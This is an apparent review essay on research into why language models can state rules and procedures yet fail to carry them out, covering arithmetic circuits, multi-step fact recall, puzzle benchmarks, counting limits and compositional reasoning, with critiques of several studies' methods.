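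The drop reached 10% when the comparison included only questions that a model had first answered correctly. But selecting questions this way makes a drop almost inevitable, because accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. Some of the "wrong" choices may also be reasonable. A person who prizes achievement might still turn down a promotion to look after a sick parent.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

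Behavioural tests show that a model has departed from its stated rule, but the answers only sometimes indicate what it did instead. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models' answers often contradicted their own numerical estimates. The models tended to favour an item because of how well known it was, its position in the question or its associations with other words. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these three cues predicted the answers better than the models' own estimates did. Models with 32 billion parameters made more use of their estimates when those estimates were reliable.

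Seeing the process directly requires looking inside the network. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. They found no sign of this method in the model's calculation. Their explanation is that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever changes to the network make its predictions more accurate.

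The school method also gives 95, so the stated rule and the applied rule agree in this case, and only the mechanism differs. However, this kind of mechanism would fail in its own way. If the estimate were off by more than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit would be wrong by 10.

The path for last digits was more than a memorized answer to one sum. The same component was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the year of a journal volume from its volume number. In the journal example, replacing the component for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is evidence that the component helped cause the prediction.

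*Circuit Tracing* explains that the tracing takes place in a replacement model, where more interpretable parts replace the original's feed-forward networks but only approximate them. The method also does not explain why attention goes where it does, so it can miss part of a calculation.

An earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), examined individual neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) and suggested that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many partial rules. For example, one neuron promotes answers such as 5 and 05, and the paper classifies it as responding to results between 4 and 6. Zhang, who cites the paper in support, says it found no single coherent circuit for any of the four basic operations. The paper also found that two Llama 3 models of different sizes had more similar heuristics than models from different families.

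### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Similar gaps appear with facts. *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) reported that models did markedly worse on simple tasks that depended on facts they could recall. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network.

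Researchers fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training them further on new facts. One fact might be which gene is expressed in the embryo, and another which drug targets that gene. The models then had to name the drug that targets the gene expressed in the embryo. They recalled single facts at least 97% of the time but got only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions right.

Dai and colleagues suspected that the first fact was present in the network but in the wrong layers for the second step. To test this, they ran a question, copied the network's representation of the first item (here, "embryo") from one layer into another, and let the calculation continue. Copying adds no new facts, yet it raised accuracy on two-step questions by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on biomedical facts, for example, rose from 12% to 50%. The gains were substantially larger than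 those from chain-of-thought prompting.

These figures are upper bounds, since the researchers chose the layers that worked best. Even so, nearly every model still got about half or more of the two-step questions wrong. A training method based on the diagnosis provides better evidence for it. Dai and colleagues trained a middle layer of Qwen2.5 to resemble a deeper one, using the same two layers for every question. This nearly doubled the model's accuracy on two-step questions without copying anything at test time.

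All of this concerns facts that fine-tuning stored in a model's weights. The problem is easier when the prompt contains both facts, because the model can read them instead of recalling them.

### Zhang's explanation

Zhang offers a general, three-part explanation of why models can state rules they do not apply, and calls the condition "computational split-brain syndrome".

The first concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. Each token has a single embedding for every context. Zhang argues that the embedding is therefore an average over the token's uses, and that the model cannot cleanly treat 9.11 as a number because it is also a date and a software version. Given the words "9.11 is a", LLaMA2-7B-chat continued with words such as "day" and "tragedy", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". Distances between the embeddings also failed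 to follow numerical order, with 10 closer to 1 (0.20) than to 9 (0.55).

The second part is about calculation. To answer 43 × 78, the network has to produce a representation of 3354. Zhang argues that attention cannot do this because it only averages existing representations, so the feed-forward networks must. But the feed-forward networks he considers compute functions made of straight pieces, and no such function equals *x* × *y* for all numbers. Training therefore makes them store patterns from examples instead of learning a procedure.

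The third part is meant to explain why knowing the procedure does not help. A model trained to predict the next token learns to imitate descriptions of multiplication and worked multiplications as two kinds of text, and nothing in the training requires it to use the description when it works a problem. Zhang concludes that models develop separate pathways for instructions and execution.

Zhang looked for these pathways by writing 250 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of five operations, in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), an equation (56 × 76 = 4256), and a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days, 4256 in all. LLaMA2-7B-chat turned each text into a vector. The instructions' vectors formed clusters far from those of the other two forms, and the equations' vectors were closer to those of the sentences about workers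 than to those of the instructions.

### Problems with the explanation

The clusters are weak evidence of separate pathways for instructions and execution, because the three forms also differ in style and only two of them contain the answer. A language model would probably represent a recipe differently from a restaurant review of the same dish. A control with texts on other subjects could show whether the clustering is specific to arithmetic.

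More importantly, the model did no arithmetic in this experiment, because the equations already included the correct results. Zhang did not check whether greater separation went with more errors, or whether changing the representations changed the answers. Dai and colleagues' work on facts shows that such an intervention is possible.

The evidence about embeddings has a simpler explanation. LLaMA 2 splits every number into single digits, so neither 9.11 nor 10 has its own embedding. If the vector for 10 comes from those for 1 and 0, we would expect it to be close to the vector for 1. Embeddings are also only the starting point, since each layer then changes a token's representation according to its context. "Day" is a sensible continuation of "9.11 is a" when nothing else in the prompt suggests arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles a question about decimals.

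The argument about attention leaves out the matrix multiplications before and after averaging. An attention layer multiplies each token's representation by a learned matrix, averages the results, and multiplies the average by another learned matrix, so its output need not be a combination of the original embeddings. Zhang correctly writes in the appendix that the layer averages the transformed vectors, but then draws a conclusion about the embeddings. Also, LLaMA 2 writes 3354 digit by digit, so the first token it has to produce is 3, which is already in the question.

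Long multiplication works on digits, so it does not require multiplying all real numbers exactly, which a function made of straight pieces cannot do. For two binary digits *a* and *b*, the function max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) is made of straight pieces and always equals *a* × *b*. The rest of the method is adding and carrying.

Zhang also argues from complexity theory, but wrongly places multiplication outside TC0 on the grounds that each carry depends on the one before. A shallow circuit can work out the carries in parallel, so integer multiplication lies inside TC0. The AC0 limit on Transformers with constant precision does exclude multiplication, but only for answers given without intermediate steps to sufficiently long problems.

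The direct evidence that feed-forward layers store patterns is no stronger. Zhang gave LLaMA-2-7B ten multiplications and ten additions and measured how closely the representation at each layer resembled the final one. The similarity rose gradually from about 0.07 to about 0.48. But each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so we should expect a gradual rise whether the layers recall patterns or carry out a procedure.

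### The reversal curse

Zhang extends the explanation from arithmetic to relations between people, and the main example is the reversal curse. A model that has learned that A is B often cannot say who or what B is. The evidence comes from experiments that Berglund and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. In another experiment, models fine-tuned on invented statements recalled them almost perfectly in the original direction and only 7% of the time in reverse. (One of Zhang's tables sets the 79% beside the 7%, which makes the contrast look larger than it was in either experiment.)

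The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve facts from the weights. If the prompt says that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, a model can usually work out who her son is, as Berglund and colleagues noted. The reversal curse is therefore poor evidence that models cannot apply a rule about parents and children.

Other examples in the paper do supply the facts. In one, Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often got this wrong, but Zhang acknowledges that reasoning models can solve it. In another study, models received complete information about a family and had to identify relationships. They identified fathers with 47% to 100% accuracy and uncles with 0% to 49%, while a much smaller network designed for logic reached 100% and 85%. These results are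 more relevant to applying rules, but they date from 2024, before current reasoning models.

Zhang expects reasoning models to have similar constraints, but leaves the test to future work. This is a serious gap in a claim about what the architecture makes impossible, since reasoning models are also Transformers. If they can do a task that older models cannot, the architecture did not prevent the older models from doing it. The wider claim that models lack principled reasoning is also hard to reconcile with recent AI proofs in mathematics.

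### What survives

The third part of the explanation holds up best, though only in a weaker form. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model calculate in the way it explains, and the model in the addition example does not. Different training can change this. Developers now also reward models for correct results, which penalises a wrong answer even when the model explains the method well. Schmied and colleagues found that even small Gemma 2 models explored more and chose better after they were rewarded in this way.

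A model's account of its own behaviour is also unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' accounts with their actual behaviour and found that the accounts reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Larger models' accounts reflected a better theory, but were not significantly more accurate about each model's particular tendencies. The school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described fits this pattern, since people usually explain addition that way. A correctly stated rule is good evidence that a model knows the rule, but much weaker evidence of what the model will do.

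Whether a better prompt can help depends partly on whether the rule is in the model's context when the model has to use it. In the ARC experiment, the model's own program was not in its context, and a prompt could have put it back. In the button game, Gemma 2 wrote down the algorithm and the correct values just before it chose the wrong button, so a missing rule can't explain its error.

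## Experiments that give the model the complete procedure

The best-known test of prompts that contain the complete procedure is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which started a public dispute about whether reasoning models can reason.

### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple chose four puzzles that can be made any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi. Checker Jumping starts with a row of *n* red checkers, one empty space and *n* blue checkers, and the model has to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it cannot move back. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.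 In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

The prompts explained the rules and asked for a complete list of moves. For each puzzle size, Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers from each model, leaving out answers in the wrong format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

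The reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed almost every time beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near the size where they began to fail on a puzzle, the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, though they usually had plenty of their token budget left.

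Shojaee and colleagues also tested prompts that included pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without the pseudocode. The researchers found this surprising because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one.

A simple explanation for the Tower of Hanoi result is that the models already knew the algorithm, so giving it to them again added nothing. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. They conclude that the models failed in execution and that it is a mistake to call this a failure of reasoning. On either view, the models failed to carry out a correct procedure that was in their prompts.

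A constant error rate per move could help explain why the collapse is so sudden. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which would roughly square the chance of success. A model that solved 50% of puzzles with 7 disks would solve 25% with 8 disks, 6% with 9 and 0.4% with 10.

The error rate was not constant, though. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves, but with 12 disks it went wrong within 50. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the whole solution for 10, so the larger puzzle made the model less reliable at moves it could make correctly in the smaller one.

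Random sampling of tokens does not explain the collapse either. When DeepSeek-R1 always output its most probable token, it failed at 8 disks. With the usual random sampling, it solved 18% of 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9 disks.

### The dispute over the puzzles

In a comment published the same month, Lawsen's main objections were that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles need longer answers than a model can write, and that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution.

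The first objection holds for the tallest towers. With 13 disks, a budget of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than 8 tokens for each of the 8,191 moves, and the prompt asked for the full list in both the reasoning and the answer. But with 8 disks, the budget leaves about 250 tokens per move, so the limit cannot explain the failures at that height. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks. They also noted that the first error usually came long before the end. With 10 disks, it came at around move 100 of 1,023.

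The second objection is correct. A boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across under these rules, and the original experiments included puzzles with more. The revised version keeps only puzzles with up to five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion stands because most models failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To test the objection about long answers, they asked for only the next few moves of the Tower of Hanoi, then sent a new prompt starting from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials with each number of disks from 3 to 10. The model still failed consistently at about 8 disks and above, so the length of a single answer was not the only obstacle.

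This does not rule out the possibility that small errors accumulated. Splitting the task into short answers leaves the total number of moves the same, and with each new prompt the model must also work out how to continue from the middle of the puzzle. In another version, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse, struggling with as few as 4 disks, and often made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

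Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited their River Crossing tests to solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which involves nearly 200 crossings. The hardest cases were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The large puzzle has a long but simple solution. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Each actor always stays with their own agent, so the rule is never broken. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has few valid solutions and no such easy pattern. A model can therefore complete a long task that repeats the same steps but fail at a short one that requires a search.

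### Different ways to supply a procedure

Some complete procedures for a task are easier to carry out than others. The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi was recursive. To move 8 disks to the third peg, a model following it moves 7 disks to the second peg, then the largest disk to the third, then the 7 disks on top of it. Moving 7 disks requires moving 6 in the same way, and so on, so the model has to keep track of which of up to 8 nested tasks it has finished.

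Another standard method needs almost no memory. On every other turn, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going round the pegs in the same direction. On the turns between, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The smallest disk goes first to the target peg if the number of disks is odd, and to the other empty peg if it is even.

Shojaee and colleagues tested only the recursive version, and their prompt allowed the model to use the algorithm without requiring it to. Their experiment therefore shows only that this prompt did not help.

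The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret. Critics had suggested that supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm made no difference because models had memorised it, so the researchers repeated the experiment with this less familiar puzzle. But the pseudocode was for a backtracking search, which tries each possible move, carries on from there, and goes back after reaching a dead end. It does not tell the model which moves are right. The shortest solution with four checkers on each side has 24 moves, but a model that follows the pseudocode faithfully may have to work through many wrong moves before finding it.

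A similar problem arises when a prompt supplies rules without a method for applying them. In RELIC, a 2025 test by Petty and colleagues, the prompt contains a formal grammar and a string of symbols, and the model has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string. The grammar determines the answer, but the model still has to search for a way to derive the string. Accuracy fell as the grammars and strings became more complex, and even the best models of the time did little better than chance on the hardest cases.

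In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-Context Learning* (2022), Zhou and colleagues used worked examples to show the model a procedure instead of describing it. The examples explained each small operation, such as every digit and carry in an addition. This technique, called algorithmic prompting, greatly reduced errors compared with ordinary chain-of-thought examples, even on numbers longer than those in the prompt. The result is good evidence that detailed instructions can improve execution, but as with other early prompting results, current reasoning models may gain much less.

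### Arithmetic with every step written out

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used procedures that leave no room for search. Each prompt contained two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 steps, and each step applied one arithmetic operation to two values that the model already had. Here is one of their procedures, worked through for the inputs 6 and 3:

| Step | Instruction | Calculation | Result |
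|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | S1 = 6, S2 = 3 | | |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 6 + 3 | 9 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 9 − 3 | 6 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 / S2 | 6 / 3 | 2 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 2 × 9 | 18 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 18 − 6 | 12 |

The answer is 12. In the last step, the model has to go back three places to find S4. If it used S5 by mistake, it would calculate 18 − 2 = 16, which is correct arithmetic but doesn't follow the procedure.

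Panda and colleagues made 55,000 such problems, in 55 sets of 1,000. The sets differed in input size and type, operations, and look-back, which is how many places back a step may take a value from. They tested 15 open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, always taking the most probable token. The table compares the shortest and longest procedures. The two rows about individual steps cover the ten models that showed their working in at least half their outputs.

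| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps completed before the first error | 89% | 28% |
| First errors that involved a wrong or swapped value or a skipped step | 23% | 36% |
| Wrong answers with no readable result | 29% | 43% |

These averages combine very different models. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, got 60% of all the problems right, while Mistral-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think got at most 2%. If every problem were equally hard for every model, a success rate of 63% over 5 steps would mean almost no success over 95 steps. The 20% accuracy that remains at 95 steps comes from the better models and the easier problems.

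Length alone did not make the best models fail. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 97% right on a group of 2,000 problems with up to 95 steps, compared with 57% over all the problems. In that group, the inputs were between 0 and 1, the operations were either all additions or a mixture, and each step used only the previous result and the second input.

Longer look-back was one factor that made problems harder. Panda and colleagues report that average accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points as look-back rose from one place to seven. Among outputs that showed their steps, accuracy fell less, from 32% to 22%, and most of the drop had happened by a look-back of four. Using the wrong value was the first error in 15% of faulty outputs at a look-back of one, and in 22% to 26% at greater distances.

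To find the first error, the researchers checked each step against the model's own earlier values. If a model in the example above wrote 3 instead of 2 for S5 and calculated the next values, 27 and 21, correctly from there, only step 3 would count as an error, even though every later value is also wrong. On average, models completed about 27 of 95 steps before their first error.

The most common first errors were arithmetic slips, some of which were only rounding differences. Raising the check's tolerance from 0.1% to 1% increased the share of steps that Magistral Small completed before its first error from 52% to 85%. Repeated multiplication also produced numbers with up to 191 digits. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

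Hard arithmetic does not explain the whole decline. Accuracy still fell on problems where every value stayed below 100, from 60% for procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 34% for those of 85 to 95 steps.

Many of the failed outputs did not give an answer in the required form. Among outputs with a readable result, accuracy still falls sharply, from roughly 71% at 5 steps to roughly 31% at 95 steps, though both figures are higher than the headline ones.

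The prompt may partly explain the missing answers. It required models to show all the intermediate steps but also to output only the final answer between tags, which Panda and colleagues acknowledge was ambiguous. The prompt gave 42 as an example of a correctly formatted answer, and in one failure shown in the paper, Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 42. The scoring used the first tagged answer, but accepting a correct answer anywhere in the output barely changed the average.

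These prompts contained complete procedures, but they weren't ideal. Every model received the same wording, no model could use tools, and the study included no commercial frontier models. The study measures how often open models fail to carry out explicit steps with one prompt. It doesn't test how much better they would do with another.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues made each step even easier. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to many five-letter words. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total is 12 after "apple" and −18 after "chair". The dictionary provides the knowledge the model needs, and the words it receives serve as the plan, so it only has to carry the plan out.

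The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, telling them to answer without writing any steps. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the smaller ones also had all the knowledge the task required.

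Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues considered whether models did worse simply because the text was longer, or because it contained their own mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, so length itself reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with a correct history. In both groups, accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history increased.

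One mistake makes the next more likely, as Peng and colleagues had suspected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that models are trained to predict the next token, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

One change to the prompt was an instruction to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. With this instruction, Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps did better in early turns. But the checks were so long that the models ran out of space sooner, and accuracy then dropped sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

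The second change, removing older turns from the conversation, worked much better. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer the fewer turns it could see. Deleting old text is a change to the prompt, just as adding an instruction is. It suits this task because the model needs only the latest total, but in the procedures of Panda and colleagues, removing turns could delete a value that a later step requires.

Reasoning had the largest effect. When Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may be why the mistakes did not lower their accuracy.

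The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, reached that threshold only on lists of six words or fewer. A shallow circuit can add a list of numbers, so their failure does not follow from theory. Reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table shows the accuracy per number that an 80% success rate would imply if errors were independent.

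| Model | Numbers added | Implied accuracy per number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though their implied accuracies differed by less than a fifth of a percentage point. These models all date from 2025, and later ones may do better. The results are strong evidence that some language models can follow a long procedure. Training a model to reason increased the number of steps it could follow in this procedure from a few to hundreds or thousands.

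### Counting identical items

Models released in 2026 still fail at the simple procedure of counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models how many times a letter appears in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a". They lengthened the sequence from one item up to a maximum of 3,000. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it gives the exact number less than half of the time.

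Wherever the tests found a clear limit, it was far below the amount of text the model can accept. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Claude Opus 5 reached 179 and GPT-5.6-Sol reached 96. Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences mean little. Models were almost always right up to their limit, then became mostly wrong within a narrow range. Beyond the limit, they often gave round numbers, and some were wrong by exactly 100.

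Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models gained a lot of capacity and others lost capacity.

Reasoning probably helps little with counting because the items all look the same. If a model writes "40 so far" in its chain of thought, it cannot easily find its place again, because nothing in the sequence marks the fortieth item. A model tracking objects that swap places, such as shuffled cups, does not have this problem because it can reread each swap. In 13 models, reasoning multiplied the number of swaps they could track by a median of 4.6, but their counting capacity by only 1.07.

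Copying out a sequence and numbering each item might keep a model from miscounting it, but only if the copy is exact. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence without counting it, and both made errors beyond a few hundred items. The models could copy more items than they could count, so copying and counting have different limits.

The researchers also looked inside six open models. When the count exceeded a model's limit, its early layers still contained a signal that rose with the true count, though more weakly than within the limit. In the last layer, the signal fell as the count rose. The network therefore still contained some information about the number, but the model did not turn it into a correct answer.

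It is uncertain how much this matters for other tasks. The first version of the paper, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, covered 126 models and concluded that they cannot stably carry out simple learned rules. The revised version presents the link between counting and longer work only as a hypothesis. Models with a higher counting capacity tend to complete longer tasks, even after allowing for their general ability. However, this result covers only 24 models, and Dai and Fan found it by comparing counting with 66 benchmarks. It remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

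Dai and Fan found no instruction that raised counting capacity, but they tried very little and describe this evidence as narrow. They put as many as 20,000 tokens of neutral text before the question, which had no effect, and they compared models with reasoning switched on and off. Their standard prompt also told models to return a single number without explanation, so a model with reasoning switched off could not write out its steps.

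Changing the format of the data had a much larger effect than changing the instructions. One leading model could count 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 when section signs (§) replaced the commas. Across 16 models and 11 formats, the choice of model mattered far more than the format. But for anyone limited to one model, reformatting the data may help where another instruction does not.

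## Experiments that combine steps the model can do singly

A model that fails a multi-step task may be unable to do one of the steps, or it may be able to do each step but not combine them. To find out which, researchers test the model on each step separately and then on the whole task.

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) gives the example of a question about which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document in the prompt identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and another says that Shirley Temple became chief of protocol. The question has the same structure as the one about the profession of John's mother. If a model can name the actress and say what post Shirley Temple held, but gets the original question wrong, it has failed to combine the two steps.

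The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly. If a model answers both parts of 80 questions correctly but gets 20 of the full questions wrong, its gap is 25%. Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites their work as evidence that increasing model size alone doesn't close the gap. It also cites other work that points to the second step as the bottleneck.

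Even a model with no trouble combining steps would show some gap, because it has to get every part right again when it answers the whole question. If it got each of two steps right 95% of the time, the gap would be about 10%.

### Matching to patterns seen in training

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the other early study, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two neighbours. Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34, which together give 343.

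GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. Worked examples in the prompt helped, but the benefit disappeared as the problems grew. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it almost perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones, even when the training data included the intermediate steps.

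Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match parts of a problem to calculations seen in training instead of learning a general procedure. As evidence, they showed that the calculations needed for a test problem had appeared more often in the training data when the model got the problem right. This is only a correlation, and common calculations may also be easier. More strikingly, 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications came with at least one error in the working, so the written steps can't fully explain how the model got those answers.

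The researchers also found that errors inherited from earlier steps usually outnumbered new ones, and took this as a sign that models can do single steps but can't combine them. However, an early error carries into every later result that depends on it, so we would expect the same pattern from a model that combines steps properly and occasionally makes a mistake.

Dziri and colleagues' mathematical argument is about such slips. If each step has a chance *ε* of going wrong and at most a chance *c* of taking the model from a wrong result back to the right one, the upper bound on the chance of being right approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*) as the number of steps grows. They assume that *c* is much smaller than *ε*, because a model would recover only by luck. If *ε* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, the bound is about 9%. But a model that checks its work can find and correct its mistakes, and if that raises *c*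 to 9% while *ε* stays at 1%, the bound is 90%.

None of the three models was a reasoning model. The argument covers cases such as repeated addition, but in the tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 made errors so rarely that it was likely to fail only on very long lists.

### Testing only facts the model reliably knows

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to remove the effect of unreliable knowledge. They asked a model for each fact in several wordings and kept a question only if the model was right every time and answered each sub-question correctly. The 390 questions were about the dates of historical events. In one, the model had to order the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War by date. The models had to answer from memory, and the prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning.

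Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 88% to 90% of questions about single facts correctly. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. These failure rates come from only 17 to 25 questions per model. All three models failed often when they had to combine more facts.

Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to identify each fact, relate the facts and then combine them reduced its failures, as the table shows. The number of questions that passed the checks is in brackets.

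| Facts to combine | Standard prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% (25) | 13% (16) |
| 4 | 70% (53) | 39% (28) |
| 6 | 79% (38) | 69% (16) |
| 8 | 81% (37) | 56% (9) |

The last three rows also include some questions with 7, 9 and 11 facts respectively. The two columns cover different sets of questions because the model answered fewer single facts consistently when given the step-by-step prompt. It also had twice as much room to answer with that prompt.

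Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B repaired more failures. It fixed 13 of 18 on questions with four facts, 7 of 10 with six and 3 of 4 with eight. The total is 23 of 32 (72%), but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

Most of the remaining failures were on questions that asked which event came after a given one. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B failed 53% of these, but only 4% of questions that asked it to sort events by date. This is odd, because sorting events requires more comparisons. The paper's example suggests that the questions may be flawed. It asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta, but at least two of them did (the Black Death and the invention of the printing press). A model that names one may be marked wrong if the answer key lists the other.

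Yu and colleagues also examined 251 failures from two side tests with shorter questions, and classed 70 of them as scoring or format artefacts. In another 27, the model answered that it had insufficient evidence, as the prompt told it to do when uncertain. In 31, it gave the wrong type of answer. In the remaining 123, about half, it confused the order of events, lost an intermediate result or attached a fact to the wrong thing.

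Even that may be too many. One example question is what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3-8B named Yuri Gagarin's flight, which is correct, but the answer key has the Cuban Missile Crisis. For another question, the key gives the French Revolution as an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. On 122 questions whose facts it could recall, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 26% right when the prompt asked for brief reasoning and 16% when it asked the question in plain text. The model answered that it had insufficient evidence 46% of the time with the plain prompt and 3% of the time with the reasoning prompt.

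All of these questions relied on the model's memory. Yu and colleagues report that failures were just as common when the facts were in the prompt, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failing 32 of 36 questions. But the paper gives the model's accuracy on one group of 33 questions as 97%, which means one wrong answer, and also counts 11 failures in that group. Because of this inconsistency, the result is poor evidence that models can't combine facts given in the prompt.

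### Selecting every correct option

Newer models also do badly on a test of combined logical statements. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) took exam questions with one correct option out of four and turned the options into statements I to IV. They wrote new options that combine the statements. For example, if only II is true, then "II or IV" and "not III" are correct, while "only IV" is not. The model must judge the four statements and then select every correct option.

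All twelve models did much worse on the new format. GLM-5, the best of them, fell from 70% on hard questions in the original format to 38% in the new one, GPT-5.4 from 57% to 32%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 57% to 27%. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 79.5% on the new format. The comparison with people is only rough, because the volunteers all answered the same 30 questions, while each model's questions depended on its earlier answers.

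Liu and colleagues sorted 408 failures by where they occurred. In 367 (90%), the model went wrong in combining its judgments into a set of options. In 86, it misjudged a statement, and some failures involved both errors. In 58% of responses to the new questions, the model stopped after one or two correct options, although it had recognised others in its reasoning.

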